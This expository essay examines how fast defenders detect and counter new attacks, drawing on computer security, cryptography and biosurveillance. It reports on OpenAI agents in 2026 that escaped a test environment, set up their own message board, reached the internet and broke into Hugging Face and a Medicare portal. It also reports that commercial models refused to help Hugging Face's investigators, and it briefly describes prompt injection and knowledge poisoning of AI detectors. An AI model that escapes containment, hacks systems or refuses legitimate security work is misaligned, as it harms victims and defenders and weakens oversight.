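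Different tests are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because a harmless event that is odd enough to trigger one test will often trigger another. Each test also takes time, and somebody has to know what would distinguish an attack from a harmless oddity, which defenders don't know when the method is novel.

When an alarm is unlikely to be real, that limits forceful early action much more than it limits investigation. If a missed attack could kill millions, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the alarm is real easily justifies a few hours of investigation, but it doesn't justify closing a country's airports.

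### Detectors outside the laboratory

All of this assumes that defenders know their detector's false-alarm rate, but a rate measured in a laboratory is often too low. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the computer scientists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why few organizations used machine learning to find network intrusions, even though many academic papers reported success with it.

Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning is better at recognizing more of what it has seen than at picking out something new. A system that finds attacks by looking for unusual activity needs training data that covers everything normal, and real networks are too varied for that. People install new software, change their habits and misconfigure things, all of which looks unusual to a system trained on last month's traffic. Even when the system correctly flags something unusual, the operator still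 has to work out whether it is harmful. Sommer and Paxson also note that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, but an analyst has to spend time on each false intrusion alarm.

The DARPA test may have introduced unknown attacks without also making the harmless activity unfamiliar, as a fair test would. The detectors' false-alarm rates did not rise when the new attacks were added, and Axelsson suspected that this was because the harmless background traffic had stayed the same.

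More capable AI could help detectors distinguish attacks from harmless anomalies. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still cites the base-rate and closed-world problems as reasons to move to detectors that look up reference material and reason about what they find. Such a detector might work out that an unusual burst of data comes from a new backup system. That would address Sommer and Paxson's complaint that unusual activity alone is weak evidence of an attack.

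However, the new detectors bring new weaknesses, including the two in that paper's title, knowledge poisoning and prompt injection. In knowledge poisoning, an attacker plants false entries in the reference material. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in the text that the AI reads. There also seems to be little evidence yet on how well these detectors recognize a class of attack that is new to them. This is hard to test because a large language model has probably read about most of the attacks that a researcher could try. For now, there is better evidence of progress on new variants, from the patched DNA-screening tools, than on new classes.

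### Checking behavior against written rules

A defender can also write down what a system is allowed to do and raise an alarm at anything else, which is called specification-based detection. For example, an office printer has to accept print jobs and report when it is out of paper. If it starts to connect to the payroll database, something is wrong, even if no one has seen that attack before. This method needs neither examples of attacks nor a record of past activity. It can raise an alarm at the first forbidden act, and rare but permitted events cause no false alarms.

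The hard part is writing the list of permitted behaviors. A fairly complete list is possible for a printer or an industrial valve, but a general-purpose computer is supposed to run programs that nobody has written yet. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which could be malware or an ad blocker that the owner installed on purpose. For a disease spreading through a city, defenders have no such list, only a rough idea of what is normal.

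An attack that breaks no rule also gets through. Cohen demonstrated this in 1984 on a computer that followed the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules for protecting military secrets. Under these rules, users cannot read files above their own security level or write to files below it, so secrets cannot leak downward. But the rules allow information, including a virus, to move upward. After 26 hours of computer time, Cohen showed a virus moving from a lower security level to a higher one without exploiting any flaw in the machine.

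An obvious repair is to add a rule that no program may infect another, and to have software check every program before it runs. Cohen proved that no such software can be right about every program. He defines a virus as a program that can infect others by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof is short:

1. Suppose there is a checker that can examine any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus.
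2. Write a program that runs the checker on itself. If the answer is "virus", the program does nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects another program.
3. Whichever answer the checker gives is wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

Cohen argues that detecting a virus by watching what a program does is, in general, no easier than detecting it by examining the code. A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, is a virus by his definition if it compiles a new version of itself, even though it is legitimate. Whether a compiler misbehaves depends on its input, so the checker would have to judge that input in advance, which leads to the same contradiction.

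This result does not mean that detection is hopeless, though people sometimes read it that way. Evans points out that it rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that is right nearly all of the time. A checker could also avoid one kind of error entirely. For example, one that flags every program would never miss a virus, though it would be useless. Every checker will make some errors, but the proof does not establish how many.

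The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could run any program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. In practice, there are too many states for this to work. A machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2 to the power of 131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

Running a program in a confined space, where any changes it makes to files disappear afterwards, can help a defender more than trying to decide whether the program is a virus. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) proposes a related kind of risk assessment and finds that software can carry it out without error for a large class of program behaviors.

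A less famous remark of Cohen's seems more important for the detect-and-counter condition. For any particular virus, some detection scheme can catch it, and for any particular detection scheme, some virus can evade it, so the advantage goes to whoever knows what the other side is currently using. An attacker who can get a copy of the detector has this advantage until the first attack, and defenders regain it only once they have a sample to study. This reasoning doesn't depend on computers. The designer of a pathogen may know what the detectors look for, even though the pathogen cannot run a detector on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts, as the program in Cohen's proof does.

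### Noticing the effects

Defenders who miss an attack may still notice its effects. Hospitals report pneumonia cases, power companies report outages, and analysts investigate when the numbers are higher than usual. This requires a baseline and people who report what they see, but defenders don't need to know how the attack works.

AIDS is a good example of this working well, but late. In 1981, doctors in Los Angeles reported a rare pneumonia in five previously healthy young men. Nobody knew that HIV existed, and scientists took about two more years to isolate it. But people with HIV usually stay well for years, and by 1981 the virus had probably been spreading in the United States for about a decade.

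The delay depends on the attack. Cohen asks readers to imagine a disease that spreads whenever animals communicate, has no symptoms, and then kills everyone infected at the same moment. He thought a delay of even one week would probably leave only a few remote villages alive. Software can behave this way, though no real disease does. In his experiments on a Unix computer, a virus gave the attacker full control in under an hour in each of five trials. It slowed the programs it infected by less than half a second, and nobody noticed. It infected even users who knew the experiment was under way.

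Effects are also ambiguous, since a storm can cause a power cut and an outbreak may be natural. Recognizing an attack from its effects can therefore take a long time, even after outages or illnesses have clearly increased. An attack that does a little harm in many places can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Measurements closer to the cause can reveal signs of an attack earlier. For example, laboratories sequence wastewater to look for unfamiliar pathogens before many people are ill.

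### An attack class that one side keeps secret

The best way to avoid all these problems is to think of the attack before an attacker does, as the DNA-screening researchers did. This works only if defenders are able to think of it. In cryptography, one side knew about an entire class of attacks for more than a decade before others discovered it.

A team at IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team already knew about a powerful technique now called differential cryptanalysis.

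The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a chosen way and studies the difference between the results. Wherever the cipher mixes in the secret key, it does so in the same way for both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference. The cipher's lookup tables make some differences more likely than others. By comparing a very large number of pairs, the attacker can work backwards to the key.

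IBM chose the lookup tables in DES to make the patterns the attack relies on extremely improbable. The attack still works in theory, but the attacker has to get the victim's machine to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages. IBM published the full cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the National Security Agency, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, IBM decided that publishing the reasons would reveal the technique and that the United States would lose an advantage over other countries.

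Some of the ideas became public in 1988, and the technique itself in 1990. The secret lasted about 15 years, during which other people kept designing ciphers. The Japanese company NTT proposed one called FEAL, and the first public attacks of this kind were against it.

Outsiders noticed IBM's silence about the design of DES, and many suspected that it concealed a weakness, or "trap door". According to Coppersmith, IBM was actually concealing a strength. Outsiders had evidence of an unknown class of attack for years but misinterpreted it.

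This is only one case, and nobody can say how typical it is, because a secret that no one rediscovers never becomes a known example. Here the side with the secret used it to build a better defense, but the same knowledge would have been equally useful to an attacker. Before 1988, an outside expert could have reviewed FEAL very carefully and approved it, because only a few people knew how to run the test it failed.

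## How long detection takes, and how fast attacks run

Recognizing a new kind of attack helps only if there is still time to act. Computer security has the best records of how long recognition takes, because specialists investigate break-ins and publish how long they took to detect. Since the summer of 2026, the field has also had detailed timelines of break-ins by AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In biology, most figures for detection time are estimates.

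| Case | Speed of the attack | Time until someone recognized it | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions, 2025 | Median of 22 seconds for one group to pass access to another | Median of 14 days | The victim found the first evidence in 52% of cases |
| Espionage intrusions, 2025 | Deliberately slow | Median of 122 days | Varies |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Minutes | A flood of traffic |
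| AI agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | Under 13 hours from a foothold to control of several clusters of computers | Roughly a day for the victim, nine days to trace the source | AI software that sorts security alerts |
| AI agent in an Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | About an hour | About eight weeks for OpenAI, 12 for the victim | A review of old records |
| Virus similar to the one that causes COVID-19 (estimate) | Doubles every three days (assumed) | When about 0.2% of people have caught it | Genetic material in sewage |

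These times are not all measured from the same point. For network intrusions, measurement starts when the intruder gets in, so the 14 days can include time the intruder spent hidden as well as detection latency.

### Intruders in computer networks

The network figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that organizations hire after a break-in. Its main statistic is dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before being discovered. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the cases the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Over the longer term, the median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 by 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

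Mandiant attributes the recent rise largely to the number of cases involving espionage or North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities, so it doesn't necessarily mean that defenders have become slower. Each of these categories had a median dwell time of 122 days. If a firm investigates more of these long cases, its overall median goes up even if each kind of intrusion takes as long to find as before. The share of victims who found the first evidence themselves rose from 43 to 52 percent.

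An outsider told the victim in another 34 percent of cases, and the attacker did in the remaining 14 percent. Attackers announce themselves most often in ransomware cases, because they lock up a victim's data and have to make contact to demand payment. Those cases can have short dwell times even if the victim's detectors catch nothing. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that victims who discovered the intrusion themselves took about nine days, while those who heard from an outsider took a median of 25.

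In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies a hidden way back into a network, the intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. They install it on equipment such as routers, which usually can't run the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers. Many organizations also delete their activity logs after 90 days, so if they discover an intruder who has been there for a year, they may be unable to find out how the intruder got in or what was taken.

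Someone secretly preparing a weapon of mass destruction would have the same reasons as a spy to avoid detection, at least until the weapon was ready. The 122-day and 393-day figures are therefore probably a better guide than the overall median to how long such preparation might stay hidden.

In many criminal break-ins, one group gets into a large number of networks by low-effort methods, such as fake browser updates, then passes its access to a second group that steals data or installs ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time between the first break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The first group now often installs the second group's software as part of the original infection, which leaves almost nothing to hand over.

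Comparing 22 seconds with 14 days makes the defender's position look more hopeless than it is. Only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved a hand-off, and the second group still has work to do afterwards. In one case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity, so a victim who reacted within an hour could still have stopped the attack.

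Still, defenders have lost a delay they could once rely on. When a hand-off took eight hours, a security team could leave a minor malware alert for the next shift. Mandiant now advises teams to treat such alerts as urgent, which brings back the problem of false alarms. Most minor alerts never become serious, so responding to all of them immediately takes many people, or software that is allowed to disconnect a machine without human approval.

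### The Slammer worm

Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anybody's help. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs its spread from records of network traffic. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. After about three minutes, the worm's own traffic was using so much network capacity that its spread slowed. Within ten minutes it had infected about 90 percent of vulnerable machines, and it eventually reached at least 75,000.

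Slammer succeeded without being novel or hard to notice. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch had been available for six months. It carried no code to destroy data, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. Network operators could see within minutes that something was badly wrong, and the traffic was fairly easy to filter once they knew what it was, but by then most of the vulnerable machines were already infected.

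In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) used simulations to study how fast defenders would have to react to a worm like Code Red, which had infected about 360,000 machines in 2001. Defenders could either identify infected machines one at a time and block their addresses, or find a pattern that identifies the worm and block every copy of it. To keep the worm to about 1 percent of vulnerable machines over a day, defenders had to react within about 20 minutes if they blocked addresses and about two hours if they blocked the pattern. These results assume that defenses are in place throughout the network.

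Blocking addresses requires a faster reaction because defenders have to start again with every new infection. It stops an outbreak only if they cut off each machine before it has infected, on average, one other. In steady exponential growth, the time a machine takes to infect one other is

doubling time / ln 2,

or about 1.44 doubling times. For Slammer, that is roughly 12 seconds per machine.

Blocking the pattern gives defenders a little longer, because they only have to find it once. Starting from a single machine, Slammer would need about 9.6 doublings, or 81 seconds, to infect 750 machines, one percent of its 75,000 victims. In that time defenders would have to recognize the worm, find a pattern that blocks it without blocking legitimate traffic, and send the pattern to every filter.

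People cannot do this in 81 seconds, so the whole response would have to be automatic. Automatic responses are practical only if false alarms are very rare or their effects are easy to undo.

### AI agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment and, from July 11 to 13, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were apparently looking for material to help them with the test.

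Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with help from AI. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Several alerts together pointed to a break-in. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, the attack ended two days after it was detected. That suggests Hugging Face detected it on or near its first day.

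*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator control of several clusters. If their goal had been to destroy those systems, a response that took two days would probably have come too late.

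Hugging Face might have been able to respond sooner. In a later report, described in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the company said that several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority and nobody put them together while the attack was under way. It was also a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a severe alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

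Hugging Face also used language models to investigate the attack. They went through the logs and worked out what had happened in hours, which the company thinks would normally have taken days. It eventually recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to the report that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

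On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether any of its data was affected. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials on July 20 and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the attack. Until then, the two companies had not realized that they were probably investigating the same incident.

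OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The following dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

- **May 26:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that agents had set up to communicate with one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- **June 27:** A security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test did not have to stop.
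- **July 5:** An outage led investigators to discover that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found.
- **July 7:** The hacking tests resumed. The next day, agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI recognized on July 20 what its agents had done, 23 days after the June 27 alert, or 55 days if we count from May 26. These intervals don't measure exactly how long detection took, because the early traces came from related activity rather than from the Hugging Face attack itself. But they illustrate how a defender can notice something and correctly identify its source without understanding what it means. The strange behavior on June 27 had an obvious innocent explanation because it occurred during a hacking test. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some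 early signals could have led to a faster response.

The delay in finding the source also matters for deterrence. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. It took until July 20 to work out whose agents they were, even though the company responsible contacted the victim and compared evidence, which a hostile developer would not have done.

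### The Medicare portal

A second incident involving OpenAI took much longer to come to light. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, about eight weeks after the breach, during a review of billions of past agent runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI was reviewing earlier activity because of the Hugging Face attack. Nobody could read billions of records by hand,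 so software presumably did most of the searching.

OpenAI then waited about four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. On September 10, it emailed the public address for reporting security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email on September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began verifying the report after the weekend and confirmed on September 15 that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

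The agency's own systems apparently never detected the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why they had missed it. Better sensors could have shortened the first eight weeks, but not the next four, when OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australian government did not.

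A detection system therefore has to include the people who pass on its warnings. In a world with many powerful AI developers, the first to notice an attack may be a company that is embarrassed by it, or a government that would rather not reveal what it can see. If Services Australia had needed to stop a threat that doubled every three days, the threat would have grown more than 600-fold during a four-week delay.

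### Looking for new diseases in sewage

Wastewater monitoring can find a new disease before doctors notice unusual cases, because infected people often shed viral genetic material into the sewers even when they don't feel ill. Most programs test for particular viruses, such as the one that causes COVID-19. These tests are cheap and sensitive, but they detect only the viruses they were designed for.

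Untargeted sequencing, also called metagenomic sequencing, does not need a list of targets. A laboratory reads a very large number of fragments of genetic material from a sample, whatever they come from, and software then looks for anything suspicious. There are several ways to do this:

- The software can compare the fragments with known viruses, which finds known threats and their close relatives.
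- It can look for signs of genetic engineering, such as a fragment that matches a known virus for part of its length and something unrelated for the rest.
- It can track how common each sequence is from week to week and flag any that keep growing exponentially. This could work even for a virus that resembles nothing in the databases.

Tracking growth requires the fewest assumptions about the virus, but it needs several samples over time. Many harmless microbes also become more or less common as the weather or people's diets change, so a short rise is not enough evidence.

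This approach is expensive because nearly all the material in sewage comes from bacteria and other harmless sources. Suppose a new virus accounts for one fragment in ten million when 1 percent of the population is infected. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will see about 100 from the virus. When only 0.01 percent are infected, it will see about one, which is easy to miss. The laboratory would have to read about 100 times as many fragments to detect the virus as reliably at that stage as at 1 percent.

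Jeff Kaufman of the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which develops this kind of monitoring, estimated in *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses With Metagenomic Sequencing* (2024) that a system costing about $1.5 million a year could detect an engineered virus before 0.2 percent of people in the monitored areas had been infected. The estimate assumes that people shed the virus in the same way as the COVID-19 virus. In a city of a million, 0.2 percent would be 2,000 people. If infections doubled every three days, defenders would have about 17 days from that point before 10 percent of the city was infected.

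The group had also tried its software, which raised 14 alerts, on 35 billion pairs of sequencing reads from wastewater. Thirteen were false alarms that staff could quickly dismiss, and the other was a real engineered sequence derived from HIV.

But 0.2 percent is an estimate of how the system would perform, and it depends heavily on the virus. If people shed only a tenth as much viral material, the same amount of sequencing would detect the virus at about 2 percent, leaving defenders only a week before it reaches 10 percent. The system Kaufman describes looks for modified versions of known viruses, so an entirely unfamiliar virus would probably have to be found by its growth, which could take longer.

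Monitoring in one place may do little to help people elsewhere. A virus could infect much of an unmonitored city before it became common in a monitored one. Samples also take time to collect, transport, sequence and analyze. If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold with each week of delay.

### The attacks that nobody finds

Dwell time is known only for intrusions that someone has discovered. Suppose ten intruders break into different networks on the same day. Defenders find four of them, after 5, 10, 18 and 30 days, and the other six are still hidden a year later. The median dwell time for the four known cases is 14 days, but the median for all ten is more than a year.

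Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They can correct for it because they know how many patients joined. Nobody knows the total number of network intrusions, so the same correction is not possible.

Because of this bias, the median detection time can rise when detection improves. If defenders in the example get better tools and find two of the remaining intruders after 400 days, the median for the known cases rises from 14 days to 24. This could explain some of the increase in Mandiant's figures, since victims also became better at finding intrusions themselves, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

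Many of the fastest detections are missing too, which biases the data in the other direction. Organizations do not usually hire Mandiant when their security software blocks an intruder in the first few seconds. These quick successes might matter more than the long failures for ordinary crime, but the long failures matter more for mass destruction, because defenders can stop a thousand attacks immediately and still lose to one they never notice.

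The OpenAI incidents show that detection can depend on someone reviewing old activity. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through such a review, and without it the breach might still be unknown. New evidence about the Hugging Face attack also emerged after the companies had published their accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and tested the site for weaknesses as early as May 13. OpenAI had disclosed part of that day's activity, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further. There was no evidence that the May attempt succeeded.

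This bias is probably largest for novel methods, because the records include only attacks that existing tools and investigators could find. An outsider who surveyed code-breaking methods in 1985 to learn how long new ones usually stay secret would have missed differential cryptanalysis, which was still secret.

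## From detection to a countermeasure in place

After defenders recognize an attack, they have to find out how it does harm, design a countermeasure, test it, produce it, distribute it, and get people to use it. AI mainly shortens the first two steps, which consist largely of reading, reasoning and calculation. It helps less with the later steps, which depend on factories, human volunteers and other people's decisions.

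The following table uses invented durations that add up to 300 days and compares three ways of speeding up the work.

| Step | Days now | Design 100 times faster | Mechanism and design 100 times faster, testing twice as fast | Everything except adoption 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the mechanism | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Design | 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Testing | 120 | 120 | 60 | 12 |
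| Production | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Distribution | 40 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Adoption | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | about 270 | about 200 | 75 |

Making design a hundred times faster saves only about 30 days. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computer's work helps little if the rest stays slow. If a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, then

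new total = old total × (1 − p + p / s).

Here p is 0.1 and s is 100, so the new total is 90.1 percent of the old one. The total would still be 270 days if design took no time at all.

If design instead took 270 of the 300 days, making it a hundred times faster would cut the total to about 33 days. How much AI helps therefore depends on which step is slow, and that varies by threat.

### Vaccines

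For COVID-19, design was one of the fastest steps. Scientists in China published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and the US company Moderna then developed its vaccine on this schedule:

| Milestone | Date in 2020 | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna settles on a design | January 13 | 2 |
| First batch for trials is ready | February 7 | 27 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | March 16 | 65 |
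| Final large trial begins | July 27 | 198 |
| US regulators authorize emergency use | December 18 | 342 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two of the 342 days between the genome's release and authorization. Mass use came much later. About half of the world's population had received a first dose by early November 2021, almost 22 months after the genome's release. At the end of that year, the share in low-income countries was still below 10 percent.

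Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health could work this fast because the COVID-19 virus, though new, belonged to a known class. Researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses, so they knew which of the virus's proteins to target and how to hold it in the right shape.

With HIV, by contrast, designing a vaccine is the slow step. Scientists isolated the virus in 1983, and more than 40 years later there is still no vaccine, partly because it mutates so quickly and inserts its genes into the cells of the people it infects. An AI that solved the design problem might save decades. A weapon from a new attack class could pose a similar problem, in which case better AI would help defenders much more than one would expect from the COVID-19 figures.

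Working out the mechanism became faster before AI contributed much. Isolating HIV took about two years, but largely thanks to cheap DNA sequencing, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 only 11 days after China reported unexplained pneumonia to the World Health Organization.

Testing took most of 2020, and some of that time is hard to eliminate. In the final trial, Moderna gave the vaccine to about 15,000 volunteers and a placebo to another 15,000. It then had to wait until enough of them fell ill to compare the groups. The wait is roughly

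cases needed in the placebo group / (volunteers in that group × share who fall ill each month).

If the statisticians need 150 cases and 1 percent of the 15,000 fall ill each month, they wait one month. If only 0.1 percent do, they wait ten months or recruit more people. A trial therefore finishes sooner when the disease spreads quickly, but more people outside the trial are also infected in the meantime. An AI could in principle predict the result without a trial, but regulators would want evidence that its predictions were reliable, and there wouldn't be much for an unfamiliar kind of disease.

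Governments can also use a countermeasure before testing it fully, and accept the risk. In 1976, the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a strain of swine flu that officials feared would cause a pandemic. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the program after doctors linked the vaccine to about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. That risk is small compared with the risk from a disease that kills several percent of those it infects. But officials have to decide before they know how deadly the disease is and, if they suspect a deliberate attack, perhaps before they know whether the alarm is real.

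In 2020, governments saved time by overlapping the steps. They paid manufacturers to make doses before the trials finished, knowing they would have to throw the doses away if a trial failed. When steps overlap, the total time depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, so speeding up a step outside that chain saves no time.

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to do much of the work beforehand by making and testing prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic. Developers would then only need to adapt a prototype.

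By 2025, nobody had met the target for a new disease. The quickest responses used existing vaccines. In early 2025, for example, researchers in Uganda had doses ready of an experimental vaccine against Sudan virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, so they could begin testing it four days after the government declared an outbreak. A prototype vaccine would probably also help against an engineered member of a familiar virus family, but not against an agent outside the families developers had prepared for.

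Even 100 days would be too long to wait for a vaccine if nobody slowed a fast attack. In the earlier sewage example, defenders had about 17 days before the virus reached 10 percent of the city. To stretch that to 100 days, people would have to lengthen the doubling time from three days to about 18, starting immediately, through measures such as distancing and closures. By then the vaccine would only just be authorized, and most people would still be unvaccinated.

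### Finding and fixing software flaws

A software patch doesn't have to be manufactured and can reach any connected computer in minutes, so AI could in principle speed up nearly the whole process. DARPA tested the early steps in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and the finalists' AI systems had to find and repair them without human help.

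Together, the systems found 54 (77 percent) of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43 (61 percent). DARPA put the average time for a patch at about 45 minutes. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. This is good evidence that AI can shorten design and some of the testing. But the planted flaws were of known kinds, and nobody had to persuade the owners of real computers to install the patches.

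Project Glasswing has tested what happens when AI finds flaws in software that people depend on. The AI company Anthropic started the program in April 2026 and gave about 50 partner organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is particularly good at finding flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in those projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

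Security researchers had checked 1,752 of the findings the model rated high or critical and confirmed that about 91 percent were real flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic concluded that the limit on progress had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

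In early September, fewer than 2 percent of the findings had a confirmed fix. The total had reached 26,153, but only 2,736 of these appeared in Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, could not reconcile the two figures.

That percentage understates the maintainers' work, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings. About 7 percent of the findings in the ledger were fixed, and some of the rest may not need fixing. The ledger listed 245 findings as withdrawn, more than it listed as fixed, which made Garrity question Anthropic's claim that over 90 percent of checked findings were real. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier also thought something was odd about the program's earlier figures and criticized the company for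 withholding details.

Organizations that fix their own code work much faster. Anthropic says one of its models helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because companies were using it on software they controlled. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier. A recent update to Google Chrome fixed 433, compared with 11 in an equivalent update in 2025.

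These companies have paid staff and can decide for themselves what to fix first. A volunteer maintainer has to read a stranger's report, work out whether it is correct, and find time to write a patch. Defenders in a multipolar world could also have trouble judging reports from outsiders. If one power's AI finds a weakness in another power's systems, the second power has to believe the warning before it fixes anything.

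### Time to exploit and time to patch

Patches also protect nobody until users install them. SecurityWeek (2026), citing Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, reports that organizations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw in 2025, up from 32 days the year before. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and organizations patched only 26 percent of these, down from 38 percent. One likely reason is that the median organization had to deal with 50 percent more flaws from the list than in the previous year.

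Meanwhile, attackers have become faster. Mandiant's figure for the mean time to exploit was 63 days in 2018, which left most organizations some time to install a patch. This year's *M-Trends* report puts it at about minus seven days. Kutscher explains that this means exploitation began, on average, before the patch was available. Some press accounts report the figure as "under seven days", which wrongly suggests that defenders still have a few days after a patch is released.

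The mean can be minus seven days even when most exploitation happens after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, but installing the patches promptly would have stopped the attacks on nine of the ten flaws.

The security company VulnCheck instead measures the time from public disclosure to the first confirmed attack. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the median for exploited flaws was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 a year earlier. Attackers exploited about 23 percent of these flaws on or before the day of disclosure. A patch can therefore usually still help, but an organization that takes 43 days to patch uses up much of the available time.

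A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists. Users cannot stop the first attacks by patching faster, because there is nothing to install. Either the software's maker has to find the flaw before attackers do, or users need protection that works against unknown flaws.

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 study by Google's threat researchers of how AI is changing the disclosure and exploitation of software flaws. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, the researchers recorded 141 exploited flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The average number of exploited zero-days rose only from eight a month to 11. Most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that were already public, and the researchers think attackers may be using AI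 to turn patches and announcements into working attacks.

Attackers exploited only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. This is encouraging, because an organization that could predict which flaws attackers will use would need to patch very few urgently. But the percentage includes only exploitation that somebody noticed, and attackers have had little time to use the flaws disclosed in August.

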